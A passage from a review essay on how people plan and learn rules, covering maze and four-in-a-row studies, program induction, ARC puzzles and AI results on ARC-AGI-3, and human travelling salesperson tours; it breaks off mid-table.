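The just-in-time player is closer to satisficing than to optimising, because she searches with an objective but takes the first route she finds to be clear. Chen and colleagues ran both models on 40 random mazes, and the just-in-time model represented fewer objects on average. It also gave the best balance of route length, computation and memory under most assumptions about how heavily to penalise these. Planning with every object did better when the penalty was high for computation and low for memory. Value-guided construal did better only when there was no penalty for computation and a low one for memory.

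### Which model fits people better

Chen and colleagues then fitted both models to the data from the original maze studies. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's responses, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Experiment | Measure | Just-in-time model | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1C | Correct recall, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 1D | Revealing an obstacle, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
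| 1E | Revealing an obstacle, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The large differences are in the experiments that hid obstacles until people moved the mouse over them. This design suits the just-in-time model. People had to find out where an obstacle was before they could leave it out as irrelevant, so they had to look along possible routes whatever they did afterwards. The results are good evidence about how people gather information, but weaker evidence about how they simplify a maze they can see in full.

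In Experiment 1C, where people had seen the whole maze, the two models fit the data almost equally well, and their predictions correlate with each other at 0.95. If one model correlates at 0.95 with both the data and a rival model, the rival's correlation with the data cannot be lower than about 0.81, whatever the rival assumes. Much of a rival's correlation of 0.93 would therefore follow from its similarity to the first model. Testing more people on the same mazes would do little to distinguish the models; that requires tasks on which their predictions differ.

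Chen and colleagues separated the predictions of two models by switching from mazes to a falling ball. People saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would land in, then had to remember where certain obstacles had been. The ball was sure to hit some obstacles, but would have landed in the same bucket without them. It had about a fifty-fifty chance of hitting others, and hitting one would change which bucket it landed in. Value-guided construal predicts that people will remember the second kind better, because only those affect the answer, while the just-in-time model predicts better memory for the first kind, because the imagined ball always hits them.

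The 50 participants were more likely to remember obstacles that the ball was sure to hit. Their memory correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal. Both models used the settings from an earlier experiment. In a separate test with 100 people, some obstacles were only painted on the background, so the ball would pass through them. People remembered an obstacle less well when it was painted than when it was solid, so looking along the ball's path doesn't fully explain what they remembered.

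This is the most telling result of the set, because the models made opposite predictions in advance. However, the task was to predict a fall rather than choose a plan, and Chen and colleagues had to adapt value-guided construal to a task it wasn't designed for. The result still counts against the idea that people represent exactly what matters to the outcome, since they seem to represent what they encounter while thinking.

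People can also do both kinds of task easily without prior knowledge, because the scene stays in view while they plan, nothing moves, and obstacles affect only things that touch them. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone planning a route through their home town would recall useful landmarks before imagining any journey. That would be much closer to applying a concept, but their experiments can't detect it because every maze is new.

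### How far ahead people look

The optimisation account also requires people to look far enough ahead to compare their options. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied this with a version of noughts and crosses played on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so nobody can search them all.

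Their model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap for the fourth, and giving each kind of pattern a weight. It then searches through possible moves and replies, following the most promising line first and dropping lines that look poor. To produce human-like mistakes, it adds noise to the scores and sometimes leaves out a pattern. When fitted separately to each of 40 people, the model correctly predicted 41% of the moves that the team had kept out of the fitting.

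In another experiment, 30 people played against the computer over five sessions. Their estimated planning depth, the length of the best line in the model's search, rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their average playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The team attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The weights they gave to the patterns did not improve. Planning depth grew in the same way among 1,000 users of a mobile app, each with at least 100 games. The app's users also got better at weighing patterns, having started out worse.

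De Groot found that chess masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, which suggested that recognition was the main source of their skill. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, treat the new study by van Opheusden and colleagues as a contribution to that debate, because it found that stronger players searched deeper. But the study's model uses patterns to score the positions it searches, and stronger players were also better at rebuilding those patterns from memory. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper recognition lets players judge more positions in the same time and so look further ahead. If so, learning the game's concepts helps make deeper search possible.

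The finding that depth increases with skill is more reliable than the absolute depth estimates. Those estimates are four to six moves for most players, which is more than players report. The model often keeps searching after its choice has settled, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, though they still increase with skill. When the team limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, estimated depth rose with the time allowed, as it should if it measures thinking, but playing strength did not. According to the model, this is because players with more time also overlooked more patterns.

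People also seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit each problem. In Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues' *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people used a finger to trace a path through all the "gems" on a grid without visiting any point twice. They had 60 seconds and earned more for finishing sooner. If the nearest gem is in a dead end, someone who heads for it first will have to undo moves to get out, while someone who looks for a path through two gems will leave it until last. A planner that considered only the next gem could solve some problems, but others needed one that considered up to eight.

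The team compared eight such planners with 65 people who had attempted at least 80 of the 90 problems, counting how many gems each person collected before first turning back. For problems that required a depth of n, the planner with depth n was most often the best fit. No single fixed depth did as well across all the problems.

The study doesn't explain how participants found the depth each problem required, which nobody had told them, though matching it looks like an efficient use of effort. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that people may size up the grid at a glance, or may start with a short plan and extend it until it works, which would again be satisficing. The result also weakened when the planners made occasional random moves, which fitted people better overall. Adapting the depth then still beat most fixed depths, but the team could not distinguish it from always planning eight gems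 ahead. The 65 participants were also the persistent ones among 160 recruits, so they may plan more carefully than most people.

People look much less far ahead when a game is new to them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 121 board games by varying the size of the board, the number of pieces in a row and other rules. Their model is "flat" because it looks only one move ahead. It scores each move by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, then chooses with some randomness. It is "fast" because it simulates only about six rounds of play to judge a game as a whole.

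In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games against each other, each game only once. Over 9,892 moves, the flat model assigned, on average, about 1.7 times as much probability to the moves people made as a model that looked about five moves ahead, and about twice as much as random play. It fitted best of the three in 37 of 41 games. It fitted less well in noughts and crosses, which people already knew, and in games where completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, when there were fewer moves to consider, deeper models fitted about as well.

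Another 238 people saw only the rules and an empty board, and estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw. The flat model accounted for 81% of the variation in these estimates between games, the deeper model for 65% and random play for 47%. Half of the participants' answers accounted for 82% of the variation in the other half's, so the flat model left almost nothing to explain. The deeper model's worse fit might have come from its more elaborate scoring, but changing only the flat model's depth also made the fit worse.

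One move, five moves and eight gems are not measurements on the same scale, because a gem can be several steps away and van Opheusden and colleagues' depth depends on when their model stops searching. In all the studies, though, how far people look ahead depends on practice, time and the problem. The beginner in Collins and colleagues' model pursues an objective and uses it to compare options, so the beginner is optimising explicitly, but shallowly. The beginner also relies on knowing what counts as a promising line, an idea most people bring from similar games.

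### Working with limited timing and noisy readings

When a problem demands more than people can keep in mind, they may change how they reason instead of just searching less. MIT's *How the brain solves complicated problems* describes an experiment in which about 150 volunteers had to work out which route a hidden ball had taken through a maze. Doing this perfectly would take four mental simulations at once, which the neuroscientist Mehrdad Jazayeri compares to holding four conversations. People can instead reason hierarchically, deciding on the ball's first turn before considering the second, or counterfactually, going back to check whether the other first turn better fits what happened later.

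The researchers first measured how accurately each volunteer could judge intervals of a few hundred milliseconds, about as long as the ball takes to travel along one arm of the maze. From this they predicted the errors the volunteer would make using parallel simulations, either strategy alone, or combinations of the two. According to *Human brains solve complex problems with simple tricks*, volunteers switched between the strategies, and artificial neural networks behaved like people when the researchers gave them human limits. Jazayeri concludes that people act rationally within those limits.

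The error predictions are more persuasive than the networks because the researchers measured each person's timing in a separate test, so they couldn't simply assume whatever limits fitted the errors. According to Jazayeri, the networks' limits were ones the team had found in people's behaviour, so some resemblance to people was to be expected.

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) asked how much detail people choose to see. Their 70 participants had to discover how flasks affected each other's temperature, colour and weight. Before changing a flask, they chose whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants later had to use what they had learned to bring a flask to a target value.

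People chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%. The share of medium choices rose from 35% to 46% over the four tasks, and people who chose medium more often reached slightly more targets (a correlation of 0.24). The team explains the choices by "representational empowerment", which is high when a person can reliably turn their current model of the task into many different ones. In practice, they measured it by which goals a person could achieve with the resulting models. It predicted the chosen level of detail better than a rule of seeking the most information did. A measure of how much people could control in the world itself was the best predictor of which flask they would change, though.

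This would be a broader objective than the one in value-guided construal, since it includes the goals a representation makes possible as well as the present one. The evidence from people is weak, though, because medium was the best level throughout and people offered three options often choose the middle one. Response times were about the same at every level, so medium wasn't simply quicker to use, but people may still have preferred it because it was in the middle. Dai and colleagues varied which level worked best, but only in computer simulations. Doing the same with people would be a much stronger test.

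### How much a good fit can prove

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters until it gives people's choices the highest possible probability. The model is then tested on choices that weren't used to fit it. The model that predicts those choices best is only known to be better than the others tested, and it may still miss much of how people choose.

Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, estimated how much the four-in-a-row model was missing. They trained neural networks on moves from a collection of 10.9 million games on the mobile app. The networks had no built-in theory of planning and learned only which moves people make in which positions. The best network predicted 41.7% of new moves, compared with 34.9% for the search model, which now used the same settings for all players.

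Many of the search model's failures were on moves that the network couldn't predict either, such as missing an obvious win, and these were probably human error. The positions where the network succeeded and the model failed were more useful. They showed that people like to open in the corners, for no strategic reason, and that the model often failed to defend against an opponent's threat because it had discarded the defensive move as unpromising before searching further. Adding a preference for corner openings and a tendency to respond to threats closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network in how much probability they gave to people's moves. A third addition, suggested by the same method, brought no further improvement.

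So a model that had already outperformed many alternatives was still getting ordinary defensive moves wrong. The network that outperformed it predicts moves directly from the position, without building a tree of moves and replies. The better evidence that players look ahead comes from testing the search model on something other than moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten players and found that they tended to look at the squares the model visited during its search (an average correlation of 0.54), even though the team had fitted the model only to the players' moves. With only move predictions to go on, one could have taken the network's success as evidence that players don't look ahead at all.

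## Learning the rules of unfamiliar puzzles and games

In the planning experiments, people knew the rules of the mazes and board games before they made a move. Someone watching an unfamiliar card game has to work out the rules from a few examples. In program induction theories, people do this by searching for a short program that reproduces the examples. These theories combine concept use with optimisation, because the concepts are programs and the learner searches for programs that score well on brevity and fit to the examples.

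### One puzzle and two candidate rules

Here are two examples from a small grid puzzle. B marks a blue cell and a dot marks an empty one. The same hidden rule turns the left grid into the right grid in both examples.

```
Example 1                 Example 2

B . .       . . B         . . .       . . .
. . .  -->  . . .         . . .  -->  . . .
. . .       . . .         . B .       . . B
```

One candidate rule, "mirror", flips the grid from left to right. Another, "slide", pushes every blue cell to the right until it meets the edge or another blue cell. Both reproduce Example 1. In Example 2, mirror leaves the blue cell where it was, because flipping the grid doesn't move the middle column. Mirror gets two cells wrong, the one that should have emptied and the one that should have turned blue.

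A learner can compare the rules using Bayes' law:

p(H | D) ∝ p(D | H) × p(H)

Here H is a program and D is the examples. p(D | H) is high when the program reproduces the examples well, and p(H) is higher for shorter programs. The same calculation can be done by adding up bits, where each extra bit halves a program's probability. Suppose the learner's mental language has 16 instructions, so that naming one takes 4 bits. Mirror is a single instruction, while Slide takes four: pick each blue cell, move it, go right, stop when blocked. Suppose also that each wrong cell adds 10 bits. The table includes a third program that memorises the examples, using one bit per cell.

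| Program | Cost after Example 1 | Cost after both examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 4 | 4 + 20 = 24 |
| Slide | 16 | 16 |
| Memorise | 18 | 36 |

After Example 1, mirror takes 12 fewer bits than slide, so it is 2¹², or about 4,000, times as probable. After Example 2, slide takes 8 fewer bits than mirror, so it is 256 times as probable. Memorising reproduces both examples perfectly, but it takes the most bits and gives no answer for a new grid.

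These results depend on the list of instructions. If "slide right" were a single instruction, both rules would take 4 bits and Example 1 would give no reason to prefer mirror. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about simple explanations was weaker because it depended on the choice of language in the same way. Here the dependence can be useful, because a theorist can choose instructions that represent the concepts a person already has, which make some rules easier to find than others. The score can also include more than fit and length. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* (Muggleton, 2023) explores learning from very few examples by preferring programs that are specific as well as short.

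The hard part is searching for a good program. With 16 instructions, there are 65,536 sequences of four and more than four billion sequences of eight. Nobody can try them all, so the theory also has to explain how people find good ones quickly.

### Rules for lists of numbers

*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of search with the performance of 389 people. Each hidden rule turned one list of numbers into another. People saw a list, typed what they thought the rule would produce, and then saw the correct answer. They did this 11 times for each rule and earned a cent for every correct answer.

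When people had to work out 100 rules for turning one list of numbers into another, they typed the correct list 52% of the time on average, whereas a random guess would succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Nearly everyone learned within three examples to repeat each number, which turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. About half never found a rule that takes the third, second and first numbers, then a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, which turns [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] into [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3].

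An existing model called Fleet searches by changing part of its current program at random and usually keeping the change if the score improves. Rule and colleagues' own model, MPL, starts from the examples and applies general techniques for turning examples into rules. For the doubling rule, F, it can go like this:

1. Store the example: F[1, 3, 9, 7] = [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7].
2. Split off the first number together with the part of the answer it explains. This gives F[1, 3, 9, 7] = [1, 1] followed by F[3, 9, 7]. Doing it again gives F[3, 9, 7] = [3, 3] followed by F[9, 7].
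3. Line up these two statements and replace whatever differs with a variable: F[x, rest] = [x, x] followed by F[rest].

MPL searches through sequences of such techniques. Its score combines fit with the length of the sequence and the length of the finished program. MPL learned much less well when the team removed either length from the score.

With 500,000 search steps per trial, Fleet and MPL both learned about as well as people. With 5,000 steps, Fleet fell far behind, while MPL still learned at least 84% as many rules as it had with 500,000. Even with 20 steps, MPL performed within the human range. People took a median of 14.7 seconds to answer, which leaves time for about 15 to 30 steps if each takes between half a second and a second. Two other models, which searched possible programs exhaustively, did no better than the weakest quarter of people, although one took more than a billion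 steps per trial.

This counts against the idea that people learn rules by brute search. MPL needs so little search because its techniques extract most of the rule from the examples. Its third step also resembles how Gick and Holyoak's participants compared two stories and worked out the schema they shared. These points give some support to the concept account, provided that "concept" includes knowing how to look for a rule.

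However, Rule and colleagues chose most of the 100 rules to suit techniques of this kind, and MPL did badly where it had no suitable technique. It never produced a correct answer for 12 of the rules, including reversing a list and adding up its numbers, which people got right more than half the time. The comparison also concerns how fast people learned and which rules they found hard, so it doesn't show what they did in the seconds before they typed.

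### Theories of video games

A player who has learned a game's rules still has to decide what to do. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built a program called EMPA that learns the rules and decides what to do, and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its shape. People knew which keyboard keys they could press and that they should try to figure out how each game worked.

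EMPA repeats three activities:

1. It looks for a theory of the game that explains what it has seen. A theory lists the kinds of object, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories.
2. It sets itself the goal of bringing together kinds of object that it has never seen touch, because those meetings tell it most about the rules.
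3. It simulates future moves using its most probable theory and searches for a way to win, with extra points for reaching subgoals and for getting closer to them.

EMPA treats all theories as equally likely at the start, whereas MPL favours short ones. EMPA narrows its search with a small vocabulary of events, such as pushing, destroying and picking up, which happen only when objects touch.

Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency by multiplying the share of levels a player won by the number of levels won per step. Someone who wins four of five levels in 800 steps scores 0.8 × 4/800 = 0.004. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on roughly two thirds of them. A standard reinforcement-learning system, which learns what moves lead to reward without learning the rules, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on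 67 games. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, as fast as the median person. The standard system took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the rest.

A tenfold margin is generous, and the standard system is a weak comparison, as Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge. The players' behaviour in the games is better evidence. Both people and EMPA went straight to objects they hadn't tried yet, and afterwards mostly avoided the ones that proved useless. Both touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while the standard system did so hundreds or thousands of times. When the team replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with random moves, EMPA failed at many of the games.

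EMPA had two advantages over people. The games' designers wrote them in the language EMPA uses for its theories, so it could always express the right theory. It also received the objects as symbols and didn't have to pick them out of a picture. People assumed that a game has one way to win and stopped looking once they had found it, whereas EMPA sometimes kept exploring. People may also plan less thoroughly than EMPA, since Collins and colleagues found that they look only about one move ahead in new board games.

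In *HALMA*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2021) distinguish three abilities that contribute to success in a game: recognising what is on the screen, grasping the concepts behind the game, and building a strategy from those concepts. A child who understands which moves a board game allows, for example, may still not know which one to make. The researchers designed a maze game that tests all three abilities together.

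### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 to measure how efficiently a person or machine can learn something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, like the example above but with up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule linking each pair and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, but none requires knowledge beyond ideas such as objects and simple geometry.

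In *H-ARC* (2024), 1,729 people recruited online each tried five puzzles, with three attempts at each. They solved 76.2% of the puzzles they tried from the training set and 64.2% of those from the harder evaluation set, and 98.8% of all the puzzles were solved by at least one person. People solved more puzzles than the best programs of the time, but their wrong answers were worse than the programs' on most of the study's measures, including the number of changes needed to correct the grid. *H-ARC* concludes that the programs weren't solving the puzzles the way people do.

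*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) found that some wrong answers varied widely from person to person, while others were strikingly similar, which suggests that people shared strategies and expectations. The concept account predicts shared errors, because people with similar concepts will misapply them in similar ways. Program induction also predicts them, because anyone who had seen only Example 1 of the small puzzle and preferred short rules would choose mirror and make the same mistake on the next grid.

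*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the very different methods machines have used on the puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% by brute-force search through programs assembled from hand-written steps. In 2024 the best entries reached 53.5% with neural networks that trained further on the examples in each puzzle. In 2025 the foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that year's winner scored 24% on them, for 20 cents per puzzle.

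A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with a record ARC-AGI-2 score of 91.25%, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Another leading entry scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). It uses a neural network for program induction. Several copies of a language model each write programs for the puzzle and test them on the examples, and a further stage inspects and revises their answers.

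By contrast, AlexNot has no neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It uses an evolutionary search, guided by hand-written detectors for basic visual patterns, to find the programs that best compress each puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the 2025 winner's neural network, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. AlexNot comes close to a pure form of the theory, and its score without the network shows that the theory can work on real puzzles without learned intuitions. However, with only a short hand-written list of concepts, it left most of the puzzles unsolved.

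AI models' high scores on these puzzles may partly reflect practice that the people who took the tests did not have. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, so that the model has less to work out when given a new one. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used ARC's standard code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A model trained this way relies partly on amortised optimisation, as a chess master does.

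### Games with no stated rules or goal

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains what the objects do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules learned in earlier ones.

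When a game doesn't state its goal, people have to discover the goal before they can score anything against it, which is a difficulty for a simple version of the optimisation account. A player who sees a shape in one corner and its outline in another might guess that the two belong together, long before the game confirms it. That guess comes from a concept, and the player has no objective to optimise until they have made it.

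The designers also needed a way to tell whether two games were too similar. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test partly answers Goodman's complaint that any two things are similar in countless respects, although the result still depends on the programming language.

The foundation tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

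Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for scoring. All ten people who tried one public game solved it, as did two of the 14 who tried another. Across all 25 games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

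The score compares how many actions a machine and a person need. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed that level. A machine that takes 20 actions where the median person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the human figure earns a small, capped bonus. Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. If a machine matches the human figure on the first four levels of a five-level game but takes twice as many actions on the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 75% for that game. The total score is the average over all games.

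The human figure for this score leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, so machines are compared with the more successful people. The score also counts only moves made in the game. It therefore penalises blind trial and error there, but it can't distinguish a player who mentally searches through many sequences of moves from one who recognises a familiar pattern.

### Machine results on the games

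When the games came out, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels.

The 99.9% score depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep any notes it writes. A second kind, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The table includes the later results that Faisal reports.

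| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

In the separate competition for open-source systems, whose results came out in December 2026, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

OpenAI had noticed in July that the harness affected results. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning.

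Some harnesses add more than memory. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to write harnesses while looking at three of the games, then tested those harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from a team at Duke University. In another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain strategies their human authors had worked out, and that these strategies help only with games they suit.

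The provider adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies no strategy. It lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as people do. The higher scores are therefore fairer for comparing the model with people, although ARC Prize has good reason to use one standard harness when it compares companies. Losing its reasoning between moves also seems to be the main reason GPT-6 Astra did not score higher with the standard harness. With that harness, its score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% as ARC Prize raised the reasoning setting from medium to maximum. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards.

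### Whether equal scores mean equal methods

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the position and plan its moves. Frieder's agents are designed to do something similar. They test guesses about a game with short runs of actions, and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Both approaches seem very similar to EMPA, which learns a theory by experiment and then plans with it.

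Other successful systems work differently. ARC Prize notes that of the three winning entries in an earlier round of the 2026 competition, only the one from Tufa Labs had the model write code, while the other two had it choose the next action. Tufa Labs also found that adding hand-made tools hurt performance. In a trial competition in 2025, the winner was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture, so that it could try as many of those as possible and perhaps reach a solution by chance. It scored only 12.58% but completed 18 levels.

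A score is a poor guide to method, even when a machine does as well as people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared people with AI models on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles. When the models received the grids as text, they came close to human accuracy and sometimes exceeded it. The paper warns against treating that accuracy as a measure of the underlying ability. In the small puzzle above, for example, mirror and slide give the same answer on any grid whose blue cells all lie in the left column, so someone who had learned the wrong rule would get full marks on a test made up of such grids.

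The machine results show that learning explicit rules and then planning with them is enough to match people's efficiency, at least in number of actions, on games new to both people and machines. That makes the combined account more credible as a description of people, but the results can't show that people use this method. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% cost almost $19,000 in computing, and a person with 20 minutes per game may have to manage with a much rougher theory. A model's written notes also don't prove that the notes drive its moves, which is a question about its internal mechanisms.

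*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games. The recordings cover 144 successful runs and 136,876 actions, or about 950 per run, and the study compares them with 250 runs by AI models on the same games. If people form rules and test them, the recordings should show them stating a rule before they make the moves that depend on it, and changing those moves soon after they reject it. The collection contains only successful runs, though, so it leaves out players who never worked out the correct rules.

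## Studies of goals that are given and goals that people invent

A player in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal before pursuing it, whereas people solving the travelling salesperson problem know from the start that they must find the shortest round trip through a set of points. Researchers can measure how well a route meets that goal, so if people solve problems by optimising, their routes should show evidence of it.

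### How close people come to the shortest tour

In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues gave 40 people twelve problems each, with 10 to 120 points. On problems with more than about 70 points, people's tours were around 11% longer than the best a computer could find. The time people took rose almost linearly, by about 1.7 seconds for each extra point. Given these data, quadratic growth was over a billion times less likely than linear growth.

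The number of possible tours, (n − 1)!/2 for n points, grows far faster than that, so people can have compared only a tiny share of them.

In a much larger study, *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 20.8 million tours from 1,107 people through an online game.

| Points | Possible tours | Average excess over the shortest tour | Average time |
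|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 6.2% | 3.5 seconds |
| 15 | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ | 8.4% | 5.3 seconds |
| 24 | 1.3 × 10²² | 11.0% | 8.7 seconds |

These players probably could have done better. They got no feedback on length, and their prizes depended on how many problems they finished, not on how short their tours were. When Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, told 28 people the length of each tour and let them try again, the tours improved. By contrast, players of *PathGame*, an online game in which people were told to make a tour as quickly as possible, took almost the same time whatever the number of points, and followed a geometric pattern when the points were dense. People can evidently work towards a shorter tour, but how hard they try depends on what they think the task is.

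### Boundaries, crossings and groups

A solver can find a nearly optimal tour of a set of points without comparing tours. One proposed method starts from the outer boundary, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. The solver joins the boundary points in order, then inserts each inner point where it adds the least length. This works well because the shortest tour always visits the boundary points in order.

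Most people's tours also visit the boundary points in order, but avoiding crossed lines would be enough to produce this pattern. On a flat map, any tour without crossings visits the boundary points in order, and uncrossing two lines always shortens the tour. For example, if four points are at the corners of a square with 10-kilometre sides, going round the edge takes 40 kilometres. A tour that uses both diagonals takes about 48, crosses itself, and visits the corners out of order. *Planning Your Route* recounts the dispute that followed, in which supporters of the boundary method replied that it still matches human performance better than crossing avoidance does.

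The third proposal, which Hélie and Pizlo favour, is that people deal with one group of nearby points at a time. Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues (2022), in *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem*, tested this on 67 students, who first circled the groups they saw in 40 patterns of points and later drew tours through the same patterns. In 52% of cases, the tour always visited every point in a group the student had circled before leaving that group, which random tours almost never did.

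However, the shortest tours followed the students' groups about as well as the students' own tours did, and better when the points were widely scattered. Anyone who found a good tour by some other method would therefore seem to be using groups. The students' pauses are better evidence that they used groups. After an adjustment for distance, they took at least 50 milliseconds longer to move to a new group than to another point in the same one. But they had all circled groups earlier in the session, which may have given them the idea. Grouping also can't be the whole method. MacGregor's *Effects of Cluster Location on Human Performance on the Traveling Salesperson Problem* (2013) found that people solved a problem faster and more accurately when a group of points lay near the boundary than when the same group lay nearer the centre.

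Yan and colleagues compared people's tours with tours from several programs. The overall score in the table averages five measures of similarity, each scaled from 0 to 1.

| Source of the tour | Connections shared with a person's tour | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Always going to the nearest unvisited point | 44% | 0.447 |
| Boundary method | 57% | 0.449 |
| Another person | 50% | 0.547 |
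| Exact solver (the shortest tour) | 58% | 0.592 |
| Trained neural network, best of 100 tries | 58% | 0.600 |

The network first learned from optimal tours, then from rewards for short ones. Given a new problem, it proposes 100 tours and keeps the shortest. If people did something similar, they would combine amortised optimisation with a small explicit search. Yan and colleagues also found that people pause longest before their first move, as expected if they plan the tour in advance.

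The table supports this model only slightly, since the shortest tour resembles people's tours almost as closely as the model's does. It also makes the boundary method look worse than it is. That method's tour shares more connections with a person's tour than another person's tour does, and it scores worse mainly on measures that depend on the order of the visits, which changes with the direction of travel. The network was also trained on tens of thousands of solved problems, which nobody sees in ordinary life. Yan and colleagues suggest that people learn from easier problems instead.

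### Being told to find the best

Someone looking at a tour can't easily tell whether a shorter one exists. In *The Role of the Goal in Problem Solving Hard Computational Problems*, Carruthers (2015) asked whether people can pursue a goal that they wouldn't recognise when they reached it. She gave 96 students two puzzles about networks.

In the first puzzle, called vertex cover, the network is an art gallery. Guards stand at posts, and every hallway needs a guard at at least one end. If five posts, A to E, stand in a row with a hallway between each neighbouring pair, guards at B and D cover all four hallways. In the second puzzle, called independent set, the dots are people and the lines join those who know each other. The task is to find a large group of people who are all strangers to each other, such as A, C and E in the same row of five. Solving one puzzle also solves the other, because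 the dots left over from the smallest set of guards always form the largest group of strangers.

All the students worked on the same 25 networks. For each puzzle, half of them had to find the fewest guards or the most strangers. The others were given a target number, which was always the best possible, and could answer that it was impossible to reach.

| | Fewest guards | Guards, with a target | Most strangers | Strangers, with a target |
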